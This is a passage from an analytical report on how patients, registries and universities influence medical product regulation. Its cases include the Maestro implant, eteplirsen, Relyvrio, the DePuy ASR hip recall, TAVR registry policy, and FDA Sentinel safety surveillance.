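The survey soon had a practical use. The Maestro system is an implant that sends electrical pulses to the vagus nerve to reduce hunger. Its main trial randomly assigned 162 people to the working device and 77 to a sham treatment, and everyone received counselling on diet and exercise. The trial measured the share of excess weight (weight above a BMI of 25) that people lost.

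Innolitics' *MAESTRO RECHARGEABLE SYSTEM* reproduces the FDA's summary of the results. After a year, people with the working device had lost 24.4% of their excess weight and those in the sham group 15.9%. The difference was 8.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 13.9), so the device probably had some effect, but the trial missed its first target, which was to show an advantage of at least 10 points. It also missed its second, which was for 55% of patients to lose at least a fifth of their excess weight and 45% to lose at least a quarter. The actual figures were 52.5% and 38.3%. The device met its safety target, since 3.7% of patients had serious complications from the device, its implantation or the therapy, against a limit of 15%, and nobody died.

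The FDA approved the implant in January 2015. The Hospitalist reports that most of the advisory panel had supported approval, partly because the device was safe and helped some people. Nutrition Insight's *FDA approves first of kind device to treat obesity* reports that the agency also considered its survey, which showed that a group of patients would accept the device's risks for the weight loss they could expect.

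This is direct evidence that a preference study was considered in a decision, but not that it changed the outcome. The panel had already recommended approval in June 2014, and the 18-month results looked better, with a 13.5-point gap between the groups. But only 72% of the treated group and 55% of the sham group remained in the analysis at 18 months.

The device also may not have offered what the survey's respondents wanted. At the trial's average BMI of 40.9, excess weight is about 39% of body weight, so treated patients lost about 9.5% of their body weight in a year. That is close to the 10% in the published example, although that example assumed five years. But the sham group lost about 6%, so the device itself added only a little over 3%. A patient who answers a question about losing 10% of body weight may not realise that counselling could account for most of the loss.

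### What happened to preference studies afterwards

The Medical Device Innovation Consortium, a partnership of companies, government agencies and non-profits, wrote a framework for using preference studies in regulation. In *A Framework for Incorporating Patient Preferences Regarding Benefits and Risks*, Ho, Saha and colleagues (2016) explain that these studies are most useful when benefits and risks are closely balanced, when patients differ widely, or when benefits and harms come at different times. They are also useful when outsiders may misjudge a condition, as with pain or itching.

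This was a case of joint standard-setting. The consortium's board included representatives of industry, the FDA, the National Institutes of Health and CMS. Members' dues paid for its basic costs, and the FDA funded the framework. In 2016 the FDA adapted its official definition of patient preference information from the consortium's work. Gebben's *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information over the Total Product Life Cycle* reports that the FDA kept the definition in its new guidance. The FDA's use of the consortium's work is stronger evidence of influence than a seat on a committee, but patients shared that influence with companies.

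FDA (2026) announced the new guidance in March 2026. It covers the whole life of a device, including choosing what a trial should measure and monitoring products after sale. Companies still decide whether to submit a preference study, which creates a selection problem. A company has good reason to submit a study showing that patients will tolerate its device's risks, and little reason to pay for one that might show the opposite.

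By 2020, patient preference studies had featured in only five completed decisions on devices, according to *Integrating the Voice of the Patient Into the Medical Device Regulatory Process*. Companies were unsure how to design a study the FDA would accept. In interviews for *Design, Conduct, and Use of Patient Preference Studies*, European regulators said they rarely received such studies and did not consider them systematically. The European Medicines Agency has since endorsed recommendations on when and how to conduct these studies, according to *Designing a Patient Preference Study on Subcutaneous Medical Devices*.

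### Scotland's patient and clinician meetings

Payment decisions differ from approval decisions because money spent on one group of patients is not available for another. The Scottish Medicines Consortium (SMC) advises Scotland's health service on new drugs. Like many HTA bodies, it considers a drug's cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a measure that combines length and quality of life. Drugs for rare diseases and for people near death often cost too much per QALY.

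In 2014 the Scottish Medicines Consortium (SMC) introduced an extra stage for drugs to treat conditions that usually lead to death within three years or affect no more than about one person in 2,000. If the SMC's New Drugs Committee does not intend to recommend the drug, the company can ask for a Patient and Clinician Engagement (PACE) meeting. There, patient groups and doctors describe benefits that the quality-adjusted life year (QALY) may not capture, such as extra time with family or a treatment that is easier to take, and a summary goes to the committee that makes the final decision. The company may also offer a new discount, and the SMC can accept a higher cost per QALY than usual.

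Morrell, Wordsworth and colleagues (2017), in *Cancer drug funding decisions in Scotland*, compared the two years before the reform with the two years after. The SMC approved 54% of cancer drug submissions before the reform and 75% afterwards, counting approvals with restrictions. The types of decision did not differ significantly between the periods, so chance could explain the change.

Morrell and colleagues also followed each submission through the new process. Of 59 cancer submissions, 53 went through it, and 38 of these gained at least some funding. They assumed that the SMC would otherwise have rejected all 53, so they describe the gain as "up to" 38 drugs. The true gain was probably much smaller. If the SMC had rejected all 53, it would have approved only 10% of cancer submissions, far below the earlier 54%. At the earlier rate, it would have approved about 32 of the 59. It actually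 approved 44, a gain of about 12.

Even this may overstate the effect of the meetings. Companies could offer discounts at the same stage, the SMC became more flexible about cost, and the Scottish Government increased a fund for such medicines to £90 million. Selection could also bias the comparison in either direction. The prospect of a second chance may have led companies to submit more expensive drugs, making the new process look less generous than it was. It may also have encouraged the New Drugs Committee to turn down borderline drugs, knowing that companies could then improve their offers.

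Morrell and colleagues looked for evidence that the meetings had influenced the decisions. They sorted the points made in 45 summaries by theme. Thirty mentioned a poor prognosis, 26 longer survival, 23 convenience and 19 the effect on patients and families. No theme was clearly linked to approval. But every summary described the drug's benefits and most made similar points, so this analysis would not detect an effect that improved every drug's chances by the same amount.

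Among the drugs that Scotland had assessed, the SMC had approved ten that NICE in England had not, and NICE had approved three that the SMC had not. The SMC had approved another 12 that NICE had not assessed. England's separate Cancer Drugs Fund paid for many of the drugs that NICE had not approved, so in practice patients could get eight of the drugs only in Scotland and six only in England. NICE also hears from patients, so this is a rough comparison between two kinds of patient involvement, in systems that differ in many other ways.

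The meetings remain part of the Scottish process, according to *Clinical and non-clinical aspects of reimbursement policy for orphan drugs*. Since 2018, drugs for the rarest conditions have had a separate route that gives patients access for three years while the health service collects more evidence. Nobody has shown whether the extra approvals improved Scotland's health overall. Morrell and colleagues did not measure patient outcomes, and the money might have done more good elsewhere.

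### Other evidence that patients change decisions

Research on patient involvement in HTA mostly describes what organisations did and how participants felt about it. In a 2011 systematic review, Marie-Pierre Gagnon and colleagues found few published examples and little evaluation of their effects. Agencies rarely assess the same drug both with and without patient involvement.

A randomised trial in Quebec came closer to this ideal, although it concerned priorities for improving care, not the approval of technology. *Involving patients in setting priorities for healthcare improvement* (Antoine Boivin and colleagues, 2014) describes the trial, which included 83 patients and 89 health professionals in six communities. In some communities, patients and professionals together chose priorities for chronic disease care, while in the others professionals chose alone.

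Groups with patients gave more weight to access to primary care, help with self-care and patients' part in decisions about their treatment, while professionals working alone put more emphasis on the technical management of single diseases. Involving patients increased agreement between patients and professionals by 41% and the cost of the process by 17%. Professionals in both sets of communities were about equally willing to use the measures they had chosen. The researchers assigned communities at random, so they were not comparing enthusiastic organisations with reluctant ones. However, the trial included only six communities and did not test whether anyone's health improved.

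### Eteplirsen and Relyvrio

If patients can change decisions, they might also persuade regulators to approve drugs that do not work. Eteplirsen, a treatment for a genetic subgroup of boys with Duchenne, became the best-known case to raise this concern. Its maker, Sarepta, based its application mainly on a study of 12 boys. The company compared their walking ability over several years with records of untreated boys, who may have differed in motivation, care or severity of disease.

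In April 2016, dozens of parents, doctors and boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy spoke in favour of eteplirsen at a meeting of the FDA's advisory committee. The committee still voted 7 to 3, with three abstentions, that a study of the drug had not shown it to be effective. It also voted 7 to 6 against the case for accelerated approval, which relied on the drug's ability to increase dystrophin, the muscle protein these boys lack. Later samples from 12 patients in another study showed average dystrophin rising from 0.16% to 0.44% of the normal level over 48 weeks. FDA reviewers thought this too little to predict a benefit. Janet Woodcock, the head of the FDA's drug centre, disagreed and granted accelerated approval that September. The European Medicines Agency refused to recommend the drug in 2018.

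The families' campaign may have influenced Woodcock, but other explanations are possible. The law allowed her to rely on a surrogate endpoint, and according to the FDA's internal records, she had also discussed the company's need for money. The FDA ordered a further trial to confirm the benefit, and Sarepta missed the 2021 deadline for its results.

The families had a serious argument against waiting for better data. Boys with Duchenne lose muscle that they cannot regain, so a boy could lose the ability to walk during a two-year delay. Few patients were eligible for trials, and eteplirsen seemed fairly safe. If it worked, delay would do permanent harm, and if it did not, they thought the main loss would be money. But the drug cost about $300,000 a year for a typical patient, and insurers and public programmes paid most of that. Accepting weak evidence also gives the next company less reason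 to collect strong evidence.

Relyvrio is a clearer test because a large trial later settled the question. It was a treatment for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerves that control movement and usually kills within two to five years of the first symptoms. In an earlier trial of 137 people, those on Relyvrio declined 2.3 points less over 24 weeks on a 48-point scale of physical function. The result was barely statistically significant.

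In March 2022, the FDA's advisory committee voted 6 to 4 that the evidence did not show the drug was effective. Patients and doctors continued to press for approval. In September the committee considered further analyses and voted 7 to 2 in favour, after a co-chief executive of the manufacturer, Amylyx, said the company would withdraw the drug if a larger trial failed. The FDA approved it later that month. In March 2024, the larger trial, of 664 people over 48 weeks, found no significant benefit. Amylyx announced the following month that it would withdraw the drug.

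The critics were right about the evidence, but the approval may still have been reasonable in 2022, when nobody knew the trial result and many people with ALS would not live to see it. Patients could reasonably prefer a small chance of benefit to none, which is also the reasoning behind right-to-try laws. The company's promise limited the damage, and patients could use the drug for only about 18 months before the trial failed. But this safeguard depended partly on the company keeping its word, and the drug's list price was about $158,000 a year.

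A preference study could not have settled either dispute, because the FDA and its advisers disagreed about whether there was any benefit. Such studies measure how much risk patients would accept for a given benefit, and Ho, Saha and colleagues stress that they do not replace evidence of safety and effectiveness. Establishing whether a drug slows decline requires a sound comparison, even though patients know better than anyone how much a slower decline would be worth to them.

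The ALS Association also had a financial stake in Relyvrio, a drug it campaigned to have approved. It had put $2.2 million into the drug's development, with a right to repayment if the drug sold well. The association would very likely have wanted a new treatment anyway, but a regulator hearing from it would need to know about the money.

### Who pays for patient organisations

Many patient organisations take money from companies whose products they discuss. *Conflicts of Interest for Patient-Advocacy Organizations* (Matthew McCoy and colleagues, 2017) examined 104 large US groups, each with annual revenue of at least $7.5 million. At least 83% received money from drug, device or biotechnology companies, and at least 39% had a current or former industry executive on their governing board. Both figures are minimums because the researchers relied on what the groups made public.

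Smaller groups seem to depend on industry somewhat less. *Patient Advocacy Organizations, Industry Funding, and Conflicts of Interest* (Susannah Rose and colleagues, 2017) surveyed a broader sample of US groups. About two thirds of those that answered the funding question received industry money, and about 12% got more than half their income from it. Nearly 8% said they had felt pressure to match their positions to a donor's interests. Groups under pressure may be reluctant to admit it, or may not notice it.

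In *Financial interests of patient organisations contributing to technology assessment*, Kate Mandeville and colleagues (2019) studied 53 organisations that had contributed to 41 of NICE's appraisals in 2015 and 2016. In the year they contributed or the year before, 38 of them had received money from the maker of the product under review or of a competing product. The researchers found 144 such financial interests, of which NICE's committees knew about only 30. NICE's policy did not require the organisations to declare most of the remaining interests (71 of 114).

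*Industry funding of patient and health consumer organisations* (Alice Fabbri and colleagues, 2020) combined studies from several countries. Between 20% and 83% of groups received industry money, depending on the study, and on average only 27% of the funded groups disclosed it on their websites. In four studies that compared funding with groups' positions on controversial issues, funded groups generally supported their sponsors' interests. Companies may have chosen groups that already agreed with them, but even then the money would make those groups more prominent than others, and regulators would hear a biased sample of patients' views.

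Funding on this scale weakens Ayres and Braithwaite's argument that a third party makes capture harder, but many groups could not operate without the money. *An Inclusive Civil Society Dialogue for Successful Implementation* (Desmet, Julian and colleagues, 2024) lists both a lack of funding and conflicts of interest among the obstacles for patients in the EU's joint assessments. Participants at a policy forum described in *Designing collaborations involving health technology assessment* (Trowman, Migliore and Ollendorf, 2024) supported a larger role for patients but were cautious about some groups' conflicts of interest. They debated whether industry money should pass through a central body, which would weaken the link between a company and the group it funds.

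Disclosure is the simplest remedy. The UK drug industry's code requires companies to publish their payments to patient organisations. The main US law on disclosing industry payments covers doctors and teaching hospitals but not patient groups. Mandeville and colleagues' results suggest that NICE could have closed most of its disclosure gap by asking groups to declare all relevant payments. But a committee that knows about a payment must still guess how much the money affected the group's evidence, and disclosure doesn't help a group that has no other source of income.

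Public funding deals with dependence more directly. German law requires health insurers to spend a set amount per insured person on self-help groups. Patient representatives can speak and propose motions on the joint committee that decides what these insurers cover, but they cannot vote. But a government or insurer that pays for drugs may prefer to fund groups that do not demand expensive ones. Setting the amount by law reduces this risk, provided the payer cannot withdraw a group's grant after a disagreement.

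## Device registries run by doctors, hospitals and regulators

A patient whose artificial hip hurts cannot tell whether the implant is faulty or the operation went badly. The surgeon may not know either, having used that model on only a few people. A registry is a continuing database of everyone who receives a given device or treatment, with their outcomes. It makes it possible to compare thousands of such patients, including those whom no patient organisation represents.

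### How a registry finds a failing implant

Australia's AOA National Joint Replacement Registry, which began in 1999, shows how the work can be divided. The surgeons' professional society owns it, and the government was funding it at the time of its *Annual Report 2010* (2010). That report gives a University of Adelaide address for the registry's staff. The government now recovers the cost through a compulsory levy on companies that sell joint implants, so a company cannot withdraw its money in response to a bad report.

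After each operation, hospital staff fill in a form with the patient's identity, the diagnosis, and the joint and side. They attach the stickers from the implant boxes to identify every component. The registry compares these forms with state records of hospital admissions to find unreported operations. If the patient later has a repeat operation on the same joint, called a revision, the hospital sends another form, and the registry matches it to the first even if a different hospital did the work. The registry also checks its patients against national death records so that it doesn't count people who have died as people whose hips still work.

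*Joint registry approach for identification of outlier prostheses* (De Steiger et al., 2013) describes a three-stage method for finding implants that perform poorly. First, a computer program compares each implant with others in its class and selects those with unusually high revision rates. Registry staff then look for other explanations, such as older patients or a single hospital with poor results. Finally, a panel of surgeons reviews the evidence, and the registry names the remaining implants in its annual report. By 2011 the registry had identified 78 implants or combinations. Another five hip implants had been listed but were removed after further analysis, so the method produces some false alarms.

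The registry cannot ban an implant. Surgeons can stop using it, the manufacturer can withdraw it, and the regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), can demand an explanation or cancel its approval. Naming an implant in the report does not automatically trigger any of these steps.

### Working out a revision rate

Implants go on sale at different times, so a simple count of failures would favour new products. Registries therefore count component-years. An implant contributes one component-year for each year between the operation and its revision, the patient's death or the date of the analysis.

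revision rate = 100 × revisions ÷ component-years

Suppose surgeons have implanted 400 hips of a new model, with 36 revisions over 1,200 component-years. All other hips in the class have had 240 revisions over 20,000 component-years.

| | Component-years | Revisions | Revisions per 100 component-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 1,200 | 36 | 3.0 |
| All others | 20,000 | 240 | 1.2 |

The new model's rate is 2.5 times as high. At the ordinary rate, it would have had about 14 revisions instead of 36. The logarithm of the ratio has a standard error of √(1/36 + 1/240), or 0.18, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 1.8 to 3.5. The Australian program flags an implant if its rate is more than twice that of its class and the difference is statistically significant, so it would flag this one, although the true ratio could still be slightly below two.

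With less data, the program would miss the same problem. If 100 patients had received the new model, each followed for one year, three revisions would also give a rate of 3.0. But at the ordinary rate, 1.2 revisions would be expected, and three or more would occur by chance about 12% of the time. To be confident that an implant is bad, a registry usually has to wait until more patients receive it or more of the implants fail.

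Measuring revisions per component-year can also make a new implant look worse than it is. Suppose ordinary hips have 1.5 revisions per 100 in the first year, when infections and dislocations are common, and 0.5 in each later year. A new implant that performs equally well will have a rate of 1.5 after a year. If surgeons put in all the comparison hips ten years ago, their average rate will be about 0.6. The new implant would seem 2.5 times worse, so registries also compare implants at the same age.

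### The DePuy ASR hip

DePuy, part of Johnson & Johnson, sold two versions of its ASR hip. The resurfacing version capped the top of the patient's thigh bone with metal, while the ASR XL replaced it with a large metal ball on a stem. In both, the cap or ball moved against a metal cup. Manufacturers hoped that such hips would last longer in active people, but the surfaces could shed cobalt and chromium particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. According to New Zealand's regulator, Medsafe (2012), the ASR gained European approval in January 2003 and Australian approval that October.

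The Australian registry first published concerns about the resurfacing version of DePuy's ASR hip in its 2006 report, according to *What is happening with hip replacement?* In 2007 it named that version as an outlier, with more than twice the revision rate of all other resurfacing implants combined. It named both the resurfacing and conventional versions as outliers in 2008 and 2009. DePuy stopped selling them in Australia and New Zealand in December 2009, more than three years after the first warning. By then over 5,500 Australians had received an ASR hip, 4,410 of them the conventional version and 1,167 the resurfacing version.

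Sales continued elsewhere for another eight months. In May 2010 the joint registry for England and Wales told the MHRA that ASR cups were failing more often than expected, according to the Health Sciences Authority's *Recall of medical devices*. Of the 216,693 hip replacement patients the registry had analysed, 2.9% had needed a revision within five years. Healio's *DePuy recalls ASR Hip System due to revision rates* (2010) put the figures for the ASR at about 12% for the resurfacing version and 13% for the XL. When DePuy announced a worldwide recall that August, about 93,000 people had received an ASR implant.

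The ASR hip led to about ten extra revisions per 100 patients within five years. If that rate held for all 93,000 patients, they would have needed roughly 9,000 extra operations in that time. More of the hips failed later.

DePuy and the regulators had reasons to hesitate. Resurfacing operations are difficult, and early failures could have been due to surgeons' inexperience or the choice of patients. *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants* reports that DePuy and the MHRA both issued advice on how to position the ASR shortly before the worldwide recall. But surgeons also had to position competing implants correctly, so if the ASR was less tolerant of small errors, that was a fault in its design.

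Regulators also did not share everything they knew. In 2012 *The New York Times* reported that the FDA had asked DePuy in 2009 for more safety data before it would approve the resurfacing version. The request was confidential, so surgeons in other countries could not take it into account.

BioSpace's *Australian Regulators Criticized for Waiting Three Years to Recall DePuy* reports a claim that faster action would have spared about 5,000 Australians a revision. That figure is much too high, because it is close to the total number of Australians who received the implant, and most of them did not need a revision within five years. If sales were steady at about 900 a year, a withdrawal in late 2007 would have spared about 2,000 people the implant and prevented about 200 revisions over five years. By the same reasoning, withdrawing the implant in Australia eight months before the rest of the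 world spared about 600 people the implant and prevented about 60 revisions. Sales were probably not steady, however, and surgeons who read the registry's reports may already have switched to other implants.

The ASR hip is strong evidence that registries influence decisions, because DePuy's worldwide recall followed directly from the UK data. Registries could also study metal-on-metal hips as a class. Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Failure rates of stemmed metal-on-metal hip replacements*, used the UK registry to show that those with larger heads failed sooner. Among younger women, 6.1% of hips with a 46-millimetre metal-on-metal head needed revision within five years, compared with 1.6% of those with a 28-millimetre metal head in a plastic socket. Surgeons largely abandoned stemmed metal-on-metal hips.

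### The US heart-valve registry

Australia's government paid for its registry directly. In the United States, Medicare paid hospitals for a procedure only if they took part in a registry.

In transcatheter aortic valve replacement (TAVR), doctors thread a new valve through a blood vessel to the heart instead of opening the chest. In September 2011, shortly before the FDA approved the first such valve, the presidents of the American College of Cardiology (ACC) and the Society of Thoracic Surgeons (STS) jointly asked Medicare for a national policy, according to a letter from the Alliance for Aging Research (2019). On 1 May 2012, CMS agreed to pay for TAVR under coverage with evidence development.

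Medicare required hospitals to enter every patient treated for an FDA-approved use in a national registry. For other uses, patients had to join an approved study. CMS's *Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement* lists one approved registry, run by the two societies that had asked for the policy. It also lists 44 studies as of April 2026, 39 of which had company sponsors.

The conditions also governed who could perform the procedure. The 2019 version required a surgeon and a cardiologist to take part in the operation together, and set minimum volumes for hospitals and doctors (American College of Cardiology, *CMS Issues Final Coverage Policy For TAVR*, 2019). An established hospital had to perform at least 50 aortic valve replacements a year, including 20 by catheter, or the equivalent over two years.

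Hospital staff record each patient's condition before the procedure, the valve used, and the results at discharge, after 30 days and after a year. Researchers can link these records to Medicare claims to find later deaths and hospital admissions. *STS-ACC TVT Registry of Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement* (Carroll et al., 2020) reports on 276,316 patients from 2011 to 2019. Over that period, deaths within 30 days fell from 7.2% to 2.5%. The registry may have helped hospitals improve, but the valves also improved, doctors gained experience and the later patients were much healthier. No group of similar American hospitals worked without the registry, so its own contribution is unknown.

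Its effect on regulation is clearer. The FDA had approved the first valve, Edwards Lifesciences' Sapien, only for particular routes into the body, and some patients' arteries were too narrow for those routes. In 2013 the two societies sponsored a study of alternatives with the FDA's permission. That September, the FDA removed the restriction, relying partly on registry data. In 2017 it approved the Sapien 3 for patients whose earlier surgical valve had failed, after reviewing registry records of 314 people with failed aortic valves and 311 with failed mitral valves. More than 85% had less severe heart failure symptoms after 30 days.

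These decisions made legal what many doctors were already doing, and spared companies the cost of a new trial. But the patients were not compared with a randomly assigned group. Registry data were probably adequate for the 2017 decision because the alternative was a dangerous second operation and the improvement was large and quick. They would be much weaker evidence for a choice between two treatments with similar results.

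### Volume, mortality and access

The registry also let researchers check whether Medicare's volume requirements made sense. Vemulapalli and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Volume and Outcomes for Transcatheter Aortic-Valve Replacement*, studied 113,662 procedures at 555 hospitals from 2015 to 2017. They divided the hospitals into four groups by how many procedures each performed through the femoral artery in the leg, the usual route. After adjustment for differences between patients, 30-day mortality was 3.19% in the lowest-volume group and 2.66% in the highest-volume group. The gap remained when they left out each hospital's first year, so inexperience at new hospitals does not fully explain it.

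The difference is one extra death per 190 patients. A hospital in the lowest group treated 27 patients a year on average, so it would have one extra death about every seven years. No hospital could notice this in its own results. But the study cannot show that low volume caused the extra deaths, because large hospitals may have had better intensive care or healthier patients in ways the registry did not record.

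Volume requirements can also keep patients from being treated. Citeline's *CMS Is Taking Another Look At Its TAVR Coverage Rules* reports that three California doctors persuaded Medicare to reconsider its policy before the 2019 revision by arguing that the requirements excluded hospitals unnecessarily. The Alliance for Aging Research also appealed on behalf of rural patients. *Socioeconomic and Geographic Characteristics of Hospitals Establishing Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement Programs* (Nathan and colleagues, 2021) found that 543 of the 554 hospitals that started offering TAVR between 2012 and 2018 were in metropolitan areas. Rural hospitals often lack heart surgeons, so looser volume requirements alone would not have led many of them to open programmes.

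Moving 100 patients from low-volume to high-volume hospitals might prevent about half a death. In an early trial of patients too ill for surgery, 50.7% of those who received standard care died within a year, compared with 30.7% of those who had TAVR, a difference of 20 deaths per 100. By this rough calculation, the move would cause more deaths than it prevented if the longer journey led more than about three of the 100 patients to go untreated. Today's patients are healthier than those in that trial, so the real threshold may be higher. The registry includes only people who had the procedure, so it doesn't show how many go untreated.

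### Medicare changes its policy

In April 2025, the FDA approved the Sapien 3 for people with severe narrowing of the aortic valve but no symptoms. Edwards then asked Medicare to cover these patients, and CMS reopened its policy in December. The main evidence was EARLY TAVR, a trial of 901 people that Edwards had sponsored as one of Medicare's approved studies. Over about four years, 26.8% of those treated early died, had a stroke or had an unplanned admission for heart problems, compared with 45.3% of those whom doctors monitored instead. Most of the difference was in admissions, while deaths were similar, at 8.4% and 9.2%.

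Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research, a US think tank, objected to the trial's design and saw no clear evidence of benefit for survival or disability, according to the center's *Edwards’ request for broader TAVR Medicare coverage gets pushback*. Her objection deserves weight because patients and doctors knew who had received a valve, which may have affected decisions about admission. Money Talks News' *Medicare Just Reversed a 14-Year Rule That Made Heart Patients Wait* (2026) reports, from CMS's decision, that about 45% of people with untreated severe disease die within four years. That figure does not describe carefully monitored patients, most of whom eventually received a new valve in the trial, and far fewer of whom died.

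The parties disagreed more about the data requirement. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons (2026) wanted it to continue until doctors knew more about how long the valves last and how often patients need another. The Alliance for Aging Research (2026) wanted Medicare to drop it. Edwards Lifesciences wanted no such requirement for patients with or without symptoms, and no minimum volumes for hospitals. Cardiologists were divided. SCAI's *An Update on the TAVR National Coverage Determination Review* (2026) reports a survey of 267 cardiologists by their other main society, in which 76% wanted the policy to change but 68% wanted to keep registry reporting.

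CMS finalised its TAVR coverage decision on 10 September 2026. According to Zenopa's *CMS Extends TAVR Medicare Coverage in Win for Edwards* (2026), the decision ended coverage with evidence development for patients with symptoms and applied it to the newly covered patients without symptoms. The June proposal had also dropped minimum volumes for hospitals and did not explicitly require a registry, although the American College of Cardiology expected registries to remain a main source of data for the approved studies (*CMS Proposes Updates to TAVR National Coverage Determination*, 2026). In July, ACC, SCAI and STS (2026) asked CMS to keep registry participation mandatory.

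Ending a payment condition makes sense once the question that justified it is settled, and Medicare did the same for implantable defibrillators in 2018. But 14 years of data cannot show how a valve sold in 2027 will perform. If hospitals with poor results or few staff are the first to stop reporting, the registry will also make TAVR look safer than it is. A cheaper requirement, such as recording the valve model, deaths, strokes and repeat procedures, might have kept most of the safety benefit.

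### Missing patients and competing interests

Voluntary registries have always missed some operations. The UK joint registry opened in 2003, but the National Health Service did not require its hospitals to take part until 2011. When a hospital leaves out an operation, the registry may also be unable to link the implant to a later failure. Missing follow-up makes death rates uncertain. If a hospital reports two deaths among 80 patients and cannot trace another 20, its death rate could be anywhere from 2% to 22%.

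Registries also record only some kinds of harm. A hip implant counts as a success if nobody replaces it, even if the patient is in constant pain or too frail for another operation. A public warning can inflate the apparent failure rate, because worried patients ask for tests and surgeons become quicker to operate. Some devices had no registry at all, as a UK review found for pelvic mesh. Claims-data networks such as the FDA's Sentinel can help fill such gaps, but insurance claims often do not identify the device model.

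The organizations that run or use a registry have interests in its results. US hospitals pay the ACC and STS to take part in the valve registry, and Medicare's policy guaranteed members of both societies a place in the operating room. Edwards stood to gain from looser conditions. Zenopa puts the world market at more than $7 billion. These interests don't show that their arguments were wrong, but the people who profit from a data requirement should probably not decide alone when it ends. Outside researchers need access to the data for the same reason.

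Registries can detect problems faster when software checks the data continuously. *Registry-Based Prospective, Active Surveillance of Medical-Device Safety* (Resnic et al., 2017) tested this on the Mynx, a device that seals the artery after a heart procedure. The study used an ACC registry to compare 73,124 Mynx patients with similar patients given other sealing devices. Complications at the blood vessel affected 1.2% of Mynx patients and 0.8% of the others. The software raised its first alert within the first year of monitoring. Continuous monitoring would shorten the wait for a signal, but the longest delay in the ASR case came after the Australian registry had published its signal.

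### Registries for radiology software

Registries have already been used to test one kind of radiology software. In 1998 the FDA approved computer-aided detection, which marks suspicious areas on mammograms, and Medicare soon paid extra for it. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) used a network of US breast imaging registries linked to cancer records to study 625,625 mammograms from 323,973 women. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, a difference that chance could explain, and detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Medicare later folded the extra payment into the general fee for mammography.

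This software was much weaker than current AI, but the study shows that a radiology registry can include enough women to detect a worthwhile benefit. The cancer records could also reveal tumours that both the radiologist and the software had missed.

The American College of Radiology, the main US professional society for radiologists, has set up a registry called Assess-AI. Participating hospitals send it the AI tool's result, technical details of the scan and the radiologist's report, with patients' identities removed. Another program checks whether the report agrees with the AI tool's result. The hospital can then see how often the two agree, whether agreement varies with the scanner or the patient's age and sex, and how its results compare with those of other hospitals.

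Pooling the data matters because one hospital sees few cases. Suppose a tool finds 92% of brain haemorrhages, and an update reduces this to 85%. At a hospital with 20 haemorrhages a month, the tool would miss about three instead of one or two, which could easily be chance. Across 50 such hospitals, monthly misses would rise from 80 to 150. The registry would need to record which version each hospital was using, since hospitals with the same product may install an update months apart.

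Agreement between the radiologist and the AI tool is a weaker measure than the cancer records that Lehman and colleagues used. If both miss a haemorrhage, the registry counts this as agreement. If the radiologist sees the AI result first and accepts it too readily, agreement may rise while accuracy falls. The registry could reduce this problem by linking scans to later diagnoses, as joint replacement registries link operations to revisions.

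So far, Assess-AI has mainly produced performance reports for participating hospitals. These could help a hospital decide whether to keep a tool, but there does not seem to be a published case in which the registry led a company to correct or withdraw a tool, or improved patients' health. Participation is voluntary, and the hospitals that join probably have better technical staff than those that do not, so problems at less well-equipped hospitals may go unnoticed.

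## Universities working with regulators on methods and data

Australia's joint registry collects new data on one kind of product. Hospitals and insurers already hold far more information in their ordinary records, and regulators often ask universities to analyse it. Regulators also fund research centres run by universities, and university staff work with regulators, companies and patients to propose ways of testing new products.

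### How a question travels through Sentinel

In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system that would look for safety problems in medicines already on sale. That system, Sentinel, is a network of insurers and health systems with records on about 129 million currently insured people. The Harvard Pilgrim Health Care Institute leads its operations centre, and universities including Michigan, Pennsylvania and Washington take part, according to the Sentinel Initiative.

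Each insurer converts its records into the same format and keeps them on its own computers. To answer a question from the FDA, the Sentinel Operations Center sends the insurers a program to run on their records. They return only summary results, which the centre combines in a report for the FDA. *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (Sentinel Operations Center, 2025) describes an inquiry that began with a published report of an infant whose blood sugar fell dangerously low during treatment with a beta-blocker. FDA staff wanted to know how many children took these drugs and how often they had low blood sugar. After reviewing the centre's report along with other case reports and poison-centre data, the FDA approved new warnings for the whole class of drugs.

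Combining results from different data partners takes some care. Suppose two partners each count heart attacks among people taking a new drug and people taking an old one.

| | New drug | Old drug |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital network | 40 in 4,000 patient-years | 10 in 1,000 patient-years |
| Insurer | 2 in 1,000 patient-years | 8 in 4,000 patient-years |
| Total | 42 in 5,000 patient-years | 18 in 5,000 patient-years |

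Both drugs have a rate of 10 per 1,000 within the hospital network and 2 per 1,000 within the insurer. The totals make the new drug look more than twice as dangerous only because the hospital network has sicker patients and uses the new drug more. Analysts therefore compare the drugs within each partner before combining the results. The same bias can arise within one partner, so analysts also match patients by propensity score, which is the estimated chance that someone with a given age, sex and medical history would receive the new drug.

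Sentinel can also search for harms that nobody suspected. A program compares a wide range of diagnoses among users of a drug and flags those that are unusually common. For the migraine drug erenumab, it flagged a group of disorders of the brain's blood vessels. Analysts then reviewed individual patients' histories and thought the drug was unlikely to be the cause. By the end of 2024, two alerts from such searches had led the FDA to open formal inquiries, and it closed both at the first stage.

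### What the FDA does with the answers

Sentinel can spare a company from doing a study. Before the FDA orders a company to investigate a serious risk after approval, it must decide that Sentinel's main system is not sufficient to assess that risk. If the system is sufficient, the FDA does the study itself. It did this for Stelara, an immune-suppressing drug, in patients with Crohn's disease, and concluded that the existing warning about serious infections was adequate.

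By the end of 2024 the FDA had judged the system good enough for 26 serious risks of 11 drugs under this rule. Between 2022 and 2024 alone, it judged the system inadequate for 134 safety concerns, mainly because insurance claims record that a patient went to hospital or collected a prescription but often lack details such as test results. The FDA has begun to add medical records from two commercial sources and four academic institutions. Drug companies expect Sentinel to replace more of their own studies as it matures, according to minutes of a 4 December 2025 meeting in the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025).

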